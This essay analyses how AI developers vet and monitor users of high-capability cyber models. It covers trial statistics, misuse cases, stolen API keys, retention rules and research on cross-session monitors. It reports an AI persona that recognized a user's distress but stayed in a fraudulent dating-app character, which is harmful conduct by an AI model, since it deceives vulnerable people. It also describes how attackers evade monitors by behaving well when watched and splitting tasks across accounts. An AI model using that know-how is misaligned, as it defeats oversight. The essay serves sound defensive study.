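In the second row, the trial turns away 1,990 honest people and one malicious one, which slightly raises the share of malicious people in the approved group. This could happen if attackers prepared harder than honest applicants or had more practice at breaking into systems.

The two professionals who joined Angelo Martino's attacks might also have done well in such a trial. According to The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations*, one worked for a company that responds to computer break-ins, and the other negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims.

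### More trials under observation

Adding trials reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't expose a malicious applicant who knows which sessions the examiner is watching. Someone who behaves perfectly in every watched session passes 2,995 of them as easily as one. If honest applicants also pass them all, the malicious share among those who pass stays at 0.50%. The 0.1% bound is still correct, but it covers only sessions that the applicant knows are being watched.

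Requiring more trials can even do harm. If applicants had to pass ten independent trials, each with the pass rates in the second row of the table, about 90% of the malicious applicants would get through but only 35% of the honest ones. The malicious share of those who passed would rise to 1.3%.

Repeating the trial helps if malicious applicants sometimes slip. If each trial exposed 5% of the remaining malicious applicants and honest applicants never failed, 45 trials would cut the malicious share to about a tenth of its starting value. But an applicant careful enough to avoid slipping in the first trial may well avoid it in the next 44.

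Singh (2026) proved in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that if nobody can revoke a certificate or observe what happens after it is issued, changing the test alone cannot tighten the worst-case limit on later harm.

*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024), by the software company KnowBe4, describes a job applicant who passed four video interviews, a background check and a reference check. The company then sent the new employee a computer, which started loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 says it suffered no data breach. The applicant would probably have passed a fifth interview too.

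Air pollution provides better data on how people act when they know when they will be observed. Some US air monitors have run on only one day in six. Using satellite measurements, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) found that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference was larger when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate cuts in pollution.

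The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar pattern. Fine particle pollution was about 9% higher, on average, when certain monitors that run one day in three were off. Of the sites that ran intermittently, 36% had worse air on unmonitored days. Among the sites with worse air on those days, 18% would have gone from meeting the federal standard to missing it if the calculation had included the difference.

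The EPA had been publishing the monitoring schedule on its website. The inspector general recommended restricting it to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and the EPA agreed.

The inspector general says these findings do not prove that any particular factory cheated. They also do not show how much a model user's behavior would change. It could change much more than a factory's, because a factory has to reschedule production to hide its emissions, while a user with a permissive model only has to type a different request. But most polluters are ordinary businesses, and a published timetable may have affected even them.

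Reviews are more likely to catch misuse when users don't know which sessions will be read. A user who knows which one session in six a reviewer will read can misuse the other five at no risk. If the reviewer picks sessions at random and in secret, each misuse has a one in six chance of being in a session the reviewer reads. Across ten separate misuses, there is an 84% chance that the reviewer reads at least one, though the reviewer would still have to recognize it as misuse.

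### How different the pass rates must be

Passing a trial is evidence of good intentions only if malicious applicants pass less often than honest ones. How much less often they must pass to justify approval depends on the harm from approving a malicious applicant and from rejecting an honest one. Kaur works this out for the decision to release an AI model, and the same reasoning applies to approving a person.

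Suppose approving one malicious applicant does as much harm as refusing 1,000 honest ones. Approval is then worthwhile only if the odds that an applicant is malicious are no higher than 1 to 1,000. Before the trial, the odds are 1 to 199, so passing has to lower them about fivefold. If 95% of honest applicants pass, no more than 19% of malicious ones can pass. A written exam or a day of supervised hacking seems very unlikely to keep their pass rate that low.

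A developer would also need to measure the malicious pass rate. For AI models, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability, to check how often the test detects it. The nearest equivalent for people would be to pay trusted security workers to apply while trying to conceal an assigned harmful goal. If nearly all of them passed, the trial would be useless as a check on intention. If many failed, the result would be encouraging but less certain, since a real criminal might prepare for longer.

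Combining tests is less effective than it looks. Suppose half of all malicious applicants pass an interview and half pass a background check. If the results were independent, a quarter would pass both. But *R-BED* advises against assuming independence without evidence, and its bounds on the share who pass both run from none to half. The true figure is probably nearer half, because an applicant with a false identity good enough for the interview has probably prepared for the background check too.

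When malicious people are rare, even a test that they fail much more often than honest people do can flag far more honest people than malicious ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a lie detector more accurate than real ones are likely to be. If 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators, a test set to catch 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The malicious share among those who passed would fall from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 2,100, a worthwhile improvement, but the agency would have to investigate or lose a sixth of its honest staff. The council also warns that such a test can create a false sense of security and lead an agency to relax its other precautions.

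The council says a trial might deter malicious people from applying, even if it couldn't identify those who did. If it kept away half of the 100 malicious applicants and none of the honest ones, and everyone who applied passed, the malicious share would fall to 0.25%. That would be a good reason to have the trial, although the council notes that deterrence weakens if people learn that nobody fails.

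Even a perfect test would miss some later misuse, because the person was honest when they took it. An employee who passes in January may be in debt by June, or a thief may take over the account. To catch either, the developer would have to keep monitoring the account over many sessions after approval.

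## Why misuse is hard to see in one session

A rocket that opens its parachute at 6,000 feet and descends at 20 feet per second lands five minutes later. By then the witnesses can usually tell whether the flight failed. They can inspect a jammed parachute or a torn body tube, and can judge the flight without asking what the flyer wanted the rocket for.

An examiner who watches someone use a model sees requests and answers. Whether these amount to misuse often depends on facts outside the session, such as who owns the target, what later happens to the output, what else the user has asked for, and who the user really is. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes cases of each kind that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel of the cases it had caught, they show that these problems occur but not how often.

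### Permission lies outside the conversation

Suppose a tester at the imaginary firm gives the model the address of the dental clinics' booking server and asks for a working exploit. The request could be worded exactly the same whether or not the clinics have agreed to the test. With their agreement, this is routine work, but without it, running the exploit would be a crime in many countries.

The tester could upload a signed letter from the clinics, but an attacker could forge one. Even a genuine letter may have expired, or may cover the office networks but not the booking server. A human reviewer could phone the clinics to check, but the model usually has no trusted way to do that during a session.

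Criminals can also work much as professional testers do. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who kept a scope file for each target, sent AI agents to look for weaknesses, had them retest what they found, and merged the results into a report. The dental clinics would expect much the same from the firm they hired. But nobody had hired this criminal, who copied about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it.

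Another attacker, whom Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Anthropic does not confirm the payments. If they were real, the attacker could have shown genuine receipts from the victims to a reviewer who asked for proof of paid security work.

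### Research that could serve either purpose

In biology, permission may not settle the matter either. An institution can approve a project that would be useful for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic gives five cases of scientists who used Claude, or tried to, for research that could support the development of biological weapons:

- One group wanted help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked all the exchanges connected with the request.
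- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how a dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could help scientists recognize a natural pandemic strain early, or help someone create one. Because of the classifiers on stronger models, all of these exchanges took place on weaker ones, and Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical.
- A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It concerned how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers let the work through.
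- A researcher built a catalog of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with new painkillers among the goals. The catalog also included starting points for paralyzing agents.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national program, largely in a medical context, and told Claude to keep some descriptions in the progress reports vague.

Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. In its own, more general wording, Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It also says that a user's intent is impossible to identify reliably in highly technical dual-use work, and concludes that a classifier cannot allow all the benefit while preventing the harm.

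Some of the details look suspicious but could have innocent explanations. The researchers or their resellers hid their locations, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to do that to use it at all, whatever the research is for. One project's reports were deliberately vague, which might have been to conceal a weapon or to protect unpublished results.

Anthropic could act without resolving the question because the accounts in the venom and toxin cases had broken its regional rules. It banned them for that reason, so readers can infer little from the bans about what the researchers intended. Someone doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken those rules.

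Researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so they would have passed even a perfect test of honesty.

A suspicious employer is not sufficient evidence of misuse either. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a developer that treated them all as weapons research would have been wrong about most of them.

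### The harm comes later, somewhere else

A failed rocket usually does its damage near the launch site, while the witnesses are still there. But someone can save a model's answer and not use it for months, and the person it harms may live in another country.

Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that used Claude to find unknown flaws in security products and tested the results in its own lab. Honest researchers do this too, so an examiner who watched only the lab sessions would have had little reason to stop the group. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. The group had also produced working exploits for several kinds of network equipment, and in separate work it tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organizations around the world.

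The delay also limits what a developer can do once it discovers the misuse. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, used the model to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a national surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on Mali's three mobile networks and can collect call records, text messages and voice calls.

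The consultant's sessions contained at least one warning sign. The consultant asked Claude to remove the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. A reader who knew that Malian law requires a court order for some of these records would have had good reason to worry. But programmers also switch off checks for innocent reasons, such as testing, and the people whose calls the platform collects were not there to object.

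Anthropic does not describe an injury to any particular person, but cites accounts by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch of Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. It banned the consultant's account, but the platform runs on the customer's premises with local models, so the ban did not switch it off the way a range safety officer's refusal stops a launch.

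In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for weapons and test-fired a guided rocket. Anthropic believes the test failed, because the group came back to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Witnesses at a club launch see successes as well as failures, but if this rocket had flown well, the group would have had less reason to return, and Anthropic might never have heard about the flight.

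### Ordinary requests that add up

A harmful project can be spread over many requests that each look ordinary. According to Anthropic, no single session revealed the full intent of the group in Yemen. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes and tender documents. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane", but they were part of an effort to get around European trade controls.

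The clearest numbers come from a fraud in which a China-based company built more than 20 dating apps, advertised their profiles as real people, and charged users to keep chatting. About three quarters of the profiles were Claude playing a character. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

The company's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing app. Anthropic concluded that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

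A developer could have watched the company demonstrate one character for a whole day and seen nothing worse than flirting. To find the fraud, the developer would have needed to see the apps' advertising or compare many accounts, which should be done through cross-session monitoring after approval.

### The user may not be the person approved

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC), describes access as restricted to secure partner and vendor environments with strong controls. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

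One member of the forum group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reports that the group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in with the employee's credentials. Anthropic may have had good reason to trust that employee with some of its systems, but it had not approved the other people in the forum.

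The account depends heavily on an anonymous source, though The Next Web reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems.

The forum was devoted to gathering information about unreleased models, and its members reportedly did not use Mythos for cybersecurity. If that is right, an examiner who read their sessions might have found nothing wrong with the requests, even though the members should not have had access.

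David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Anthropic now limits its Red Team tier to 75 users per organization, but 20 organizations could still have 1,500 users in total, any of whom could share access with a friend.

A thief can use a stolen API key without inside help, generally until its owner or the provider cancels it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thefts of model access that Mandiant, Google's security response business, investigated at companies in several industries. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the total at some reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

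Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that thieves in one case made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours. Thieves also resell the access. One service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim company with nearly $1 million in costs. In several incidents, the victim had never turned on the model services that the thieves used. An examiner who tested the victim's staff would have learned nothing about the people using the stolen access.

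Stolen keys also hide the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organizations for a month using only stolen keys. The activist took about 140,000 records that included users' political opinions from one political campaign platform. In another case, attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

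If the dental firm passed every test and its key was then stolen, the thief would benefit from the firm's good record. Under Anthropic's rule that approved organizations replace their keys at least every seven days, a thief with one stolen key would have needed another within a week, which would have made the month-long campaign harder to sustain. But 500,000 calls in eight hours fit easily between two replacements, and malicious software that stays on a victim's computer can send the thief each new key.

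Most of this evidence concerns ordinary access. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report, the illicit copying of a model's capabilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models. But Anthropic says some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. The Russian-speaking extortionist who kept scope files wanted an unreleased Claude model, and a campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the forum members succeeded with one contractor's credentials and a guess.

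### Some misuse is obvious at once

A skeptic could reply that plenty of misuse does show in a single request. Someone who asks for help emptying a stranger's bank account has revealed their purpose. Developers also consider a few subjects too dangerous for general use, whatever reason the user gives. Anthropic blocks work on making pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic, and recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

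These blocks often work. One Iranian operator, who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran, made direct, openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten of them. In the bird flu case, the classifiers kept the researcher on models that could give only limited help.

A blocked request can also start a useful investigation. When the classifier stopped the chikungunya application, Anthropic looked further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used, but the operator had access again within days.

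Safeguards block individual requests, but an access decision is about a person. Two linked Iranian security units asked Claude for propaganda and profiles of individuals, and Claude refused when the request was explicit. The safeguards let through many of the same users' requests for surveillance software. A reviewer who saw only the software sessions would have seen few or no refusals.

Anthropic observes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. An attacker who has read the developer's rules can avoid stating a purpose, especially during a supervised trial. Honest applicants and careful attackers can therefore both complete a session without a blocked request, and by Bayes' rule such a session does little to distinguish them. A blocked request isn't proof of bad intent either, since a scientist trying to detect the next pandemic strain may ask about the same mutations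 as someone trying to create it.

Blocks also reveal less about users in the higher tiers, because the developer has deliberately removed many of the blocks for those tiers. A request for a working exploit might draw attention to an ordinary user, but it is routine for an approved penetration tester. An attacker with Red Team Access could have attempted every task in Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 without triggering a block.

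## Monitoring, renewal and withdrawal after access is granted

When a developer removes blocks for an approved user, it needs another way to notice misuse. It can keep a record of the user's sessions for a while and examine them together. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this by default, though each makes exceptions for customers who cannot let an outside company keep their data.

### From a stored prompt to a lost permission

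Suppose a tester at the dental firm uses Claude Mythos 5.2 to attack a server that the clinics never listed. Under Anthropic's published terms, the firm could lose its access in five steps:

1. Anthropic stores the tester's prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.
2. Automated systems search the stored records, including for patterns across many requests, and flag anything that looks harmful.
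3. One of a small group of approved reviewers opens the flagged conversation, and a tamper-proof log records that they did so. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read conversations that the systems have not flagged.
4. Anthropic deletes the firm's other records after the 30 days, but it may keep the flagged session for up to two years.
5. If the activity broke the rules, Anthropic can narrow the firm's access or withdraw it.

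The 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies it by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the rule applies to, so far three Mythos releases and three Fable releases. Fable, the version on general sale, uses the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards.

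Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are not on that list, so some business customers can still use them without Anthropic storing anything. But anyone who joins the Cyber Verification Program must normally accept data retention and human review of flags for those models too.

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people. Approval for Daybreak does not exempt a customer from this logging.

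The last of the five steps gives the developer a lot of freedom. Anthropic may act "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove a firm that serves clients without separate approval, even if the work was harmless. When a range safety officer stops a flight, the flyer keeps their certification level and can come back next month with a better rocket, whereas a security firm that loses access may have to tell clients that it can't finish their tests.

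### Customers whose records the developer does not hold

Under zero data retention, the developer discards the prompt and the answer after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because strict rules govern who may see their data. Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to annoy them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a company risk report that calls the rule a threat to Anthropic's business but "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

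Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review the content. The customer has to assign staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

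Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases in fall 2026. By early December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed it among the arrangements open to eligible organizations, but the Cyber Verification Program's page still described it as not generally available. In the meantime, Anthropic lets some customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. It can change or end that exception, including in response to misuse.

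An organization with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for its internal work. A company could therefore have permission to write exploits while Anthropic keeps no ordinary record of its requests. Classifiers still check each request, but they can't compare it with earlier requests that were discarded. Anthropic presumably trusts the organizations it exempts, but their credentials could still be stolen.

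OpenAI is stricter about its most specialized security model, GPT-6 Cyber. A project with zero retention can use the model only if it sets up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's new system. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the records stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but not the content, and can use that information to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can share its records with OpenAI to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never offered zero retention.

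Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. A bank wants to know that a thief has its API key, and its security team can tell faster than Anthropic can whether a strange request came from a colleague. Customer alerts work badly when they go to the wrongdoer, as they would have with the company behind the fake dating profiles. A dishonest employee who manages the alert queue, as someone in Angelo Martino's position might, could also close the alert. OpenAI's limited signal offers some protection because someone outside the company knows an alert exists, but an appeal then depends on records the suspect holds and can choose from.

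OpenAI also has a stronger option, called Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can end zero retention on particular models for a particular customer, then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. It must warn the customer in writing first. A thief using a stolen key might never see the warning, but a malicious customer would, and could behave well from then on.

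### Most flagged accounts would be honest

A simple calculation shows why monitoring can find people whom a trial would miss, and why a flag should not end someone's access automatically.

Suppose that 2% of a malicious user's sessions involve misuse and that the monitor catches half of those. Each session then has a 1% chance (0.02 × 0.5) of exposing the user. Over 300 sessions, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

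Now suppose a program has 10,000 accounts, 50 of them malicious, and each account runs 300 sessions. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of honest sessions, an honest account has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of at least one false alarm. The monitor flags about 48 of the malicious accounts and about 2,580 of the 9,950 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

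A developer that withdrew access after a single flag would cut off a quarter of its honest customers, perhaps including a hospital team still repairing the damage from a break-in. So a person has to review the flagged sessions first. At half an hour per account, that would take one reviewer about 33 weeks of full-time work.

The reviewer could save time by starting with accounts that have several flags:

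| Flags needed before review | Malicious accounts reviewed | Honest accounts reviewed | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,580 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 40 | 367 | 10% |
| 3 | 29 | 36 | 45% |

Waiting for a third flag cuts the work by almost 98%, but it misses 21 of the 50 malicious accounts. Severity should matter too, since one flag for work on a pandemic pathogen deserves attention sooner than three for scanning a network.

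All these figures assume that the monitor's results in different sessions are independent, but real monitors probably repeat their mistakes. If this one always detected the methods of 25 malicious users and never detected those of the other 25, it would still catch half of all misuse. But after 300 sessions it would have found about 25 people instead of 48, and another 300 sessions would not reveal the rest.

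False alarms can cluster in the same way. The example produces about 2,985 of them. If they all came from 100 honest firms with unusual work, each firm would have about 30, and the three-flag rule would select all 100. A penetration tester who routinely writes exploits could easily be in that group.

A human reviewer can break this pattern by finding out why the flags keep appearing. For the dental job, the reviewer could compare the server's address with the firm's approved plan, then phone the clinics. If the clinics added the server to the test that morning, the reviewer could clear the flag and record the change so the next session isn't flagged for the same reason. If the clinics have never heard of the server, the reviewer still has to work out whether the tester chose it or failed to notice what the model was doing.

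Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly upheld one in a hundred flags on honest accounts, 26 honest customers would lose access, about half the number of malicious accounts in the program. That is a good reason to narrow access before withdrawing it when the evidence is unclear. A developer could suspend exploit writing for one tester while the rest of the firm continues defensive work. But if the evidence points to an attack in progress, it makes more sense to cut off the account immediately and apologize later if necessary.

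### What cross-session monitoring has achieved in tests

The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the example is optimistic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor for attacks that spread one harmful task over several accounts. The monitor refused at least 1.4% of harmless conversations.

Their system begins with an ordinary monitor, a language model that gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to cluster the conversation with related ones from other users. If the request looks suspicious enough, or if its cluster has gathered enough suspicious material, a second monitor reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.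 Several mildly odd requests from different accounts can trigger this second check even if none would alone.

Clustering reduces computation because the system compares each request with a summary of each cluster instead of with every past conversation. This adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

The researchers mixed 50 simulated attacks into records of coding agents and web browsing, and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless material. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

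| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-session | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

Monitoring across accounts helps. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a cross-account monitor on a more sensitive setting caught 85% of attacks while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor refused 9.01% of harmless conversations at the same catch rate.

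These error rates are still far too high to judge accounts by a single flag. With a 1.47% chance of a false alarm per session, almost 99% of honest accounts in the worked example would be flagged at least once in 300 sessions, so a flagged account would be hardly more likely to be malicious than any other. Misuse is also much rarer in the example than in the experiment, occurring in only 300 of 3 million sessions, or one in 10,000. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

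The rule in the experiment was also easier to enforce than the rules a developer has for its upper tiers. The monitor treated the exploit tasks as forbidden and ordinary software work as allowed. Red Team Access allows exploit work, and whether that work is misuse often depends on a permission that the text doesn't show. Twenty honest firms testing for the same newly published flaw might also look like one attack spread over 20 accounts. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model might judge the same evidence better.

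Six security testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the system, with full knowledge of how it worked. They produced more than 100,000 attacks, and the researchers used the results to improve it. One early problem was that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor was useful against attackers who repeatedly try to talk a model out of its safeguards, because they tend to reuse their wording when they switch accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

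A monitor that recognizes misuse may still do so at the wrong moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. In some of them, the user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests within one conversation. On these, the best type of monitor scored 0.95 on a standard measure, which means roughly that it would rate a harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one 95% of the time.

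The researchers then checked whether each monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it achieved the goal. In one transcript, that period runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would stop a user who had not yet done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the agent had sent the stolen data. Every monitor did poorly at this on the split-up requests. A late flag is still a good reason to withdraw access, but withdrawal doesn't recover the stolen data. Because a language model wrote most of these conversations and simulated the tools, monitors may perform differently on real users.

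### When approval should end

Neither company's program page lists an expiry date for approvals. A testing firm that qualifies this month with a recent client reference could still have Red Team Access in 2030 without having supplied a newer reference. Tripoli's certification levels, by contrast, can lapse when membership does.

An expiry date would limit how long a developer relies on outdated facts. At renewal, the dental firm could confirm who leads its team, remove testers who have left, and provide a new reference. If the program had 10,000 accounts and each renewed once a year, staff would process about 40 renewals every working day. They could keep most reviews short and save the full review for firms with new owners or unresolved flags.

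A malicious firm could renew its documents as easily as it obtained them, so the record of how it used the model would be more useful. But under the 30-day rule, a developer would have only the last month of ordinary conversations and any older sessions it had flagged. The developer could instead keep a tally of each account's sessions, flags and review decisions, which would show a reviewer whether the account had raised concerns during the year without preserving everything its users typed.

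Providers can also check users again when they release a new model. OpenAI already does this to some extent. GPT-5.5-Cyber leaves the API on February 1, 2027, and customers who want to replace it with GPT-6 Cyber will need separate approval for that model. Anthropic does not review users again when it adds a model to its tiers. But if it classes the model as covered, the 30-day rule applies, so monitoring can become stricter as models get stronger.

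Changes to the security rules, such as Anthropic's December 15 deadline for Defense Access, can also act as a partial renewal. The system checks a firm's setup automatically, without anyone having to reapply, but it can't check whether the firm still does honest work.

If every customer had to start at a lower tier, a malicious user who misused it at the 2% rate in the worked example would very probably be detected within 300 sessions, but a patient one would behave well until promoted. The waiting period would therefore mostly catch impatient or careless people.

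The developer would also learn what normal use looks like for that customer. If the dental firm's four testers had worked office hours for three months, half a million calls in one night would stand out as a likely theft of the key. The developer could suspend the key before deciding whether anyone at the firm had done anything wrong.

### The privacy cost and the remaining gaps

Records of security work are unusually sensitive because a penetration tester's prompts may include a client's network layout, working passwords and unrepaired flaws. A developer that stores a month of such records from thousands of firms creates an attractive target for thieves. The dental clinics might reasonably object to this storage even if they trust the firm they hired.

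The developer could keep flagged sessions for up to two years, which adds to the harm. In the worked example, most flags are wrong, so most of these sessions would belong to honest users. The developer could reduce the harm by deleting a session as soon as a reviewer clears it, unless the law requires otherwise.

Customer-controlled storage helps, but automated systems still have to read the content to monitor it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask what "zero retention" covers, since a provider might discard prompts but keep metadata or safety signals. Some features also need storage to work. On Anthropic's API, for instance, uploaded files remain until the customer deletes them or they expire, even under a zero retention agreement.

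Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and related tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems. The unsolved problems Tetali lists include appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are difficult because, to settle a dispute, somebody has to see what happened.

Even with full records, a monitor can miss a slow project. If an attacker spreads the work over six months and no single step raises a flag, the developer will have deleted the records of the first five months by the time the attacker takes the last step. Longer retention would help, but it would reduce every honest customer's privacy.

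Monitoring is also weak against someone who needs the model only once. The user in the worked example misuses it in about six of 300 sessions, which gives the monitor several chances to detect the misuse. A user who needs a single exploit has a 50% chance of getting it unnoticed, and keeps it even if the monitor flags the session afterwards.

Finally, each developer sees only its own traffic. An attacker who plans a break-in with one company's model and writes the tools with another's leaves part of the evidence with each. Either company could examine every session with its own model and still find nothing that justifies withdrawing access.

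## Who does the certifying

In rocketry, the associations rather than the motor manufacturers decide who may buy large motors. In AI, the company that sells a model normally also vets its customers. For a few weeks in June and July 2026, the US government took over part of the vetting.

### What the government did in June 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets developers volunteer to have federal agencies test a powerful model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get it. Developers can also work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing, but the law firm Ropes & Gray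 (2026) warned that companies could come to be expected to follow its voluntary arrangements.

Ten days later, Anthropic received a mandatory order. It had just released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, described the order as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

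Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A ban based on nationality was poorly suited to this problem because a bypass works just as well for an American.

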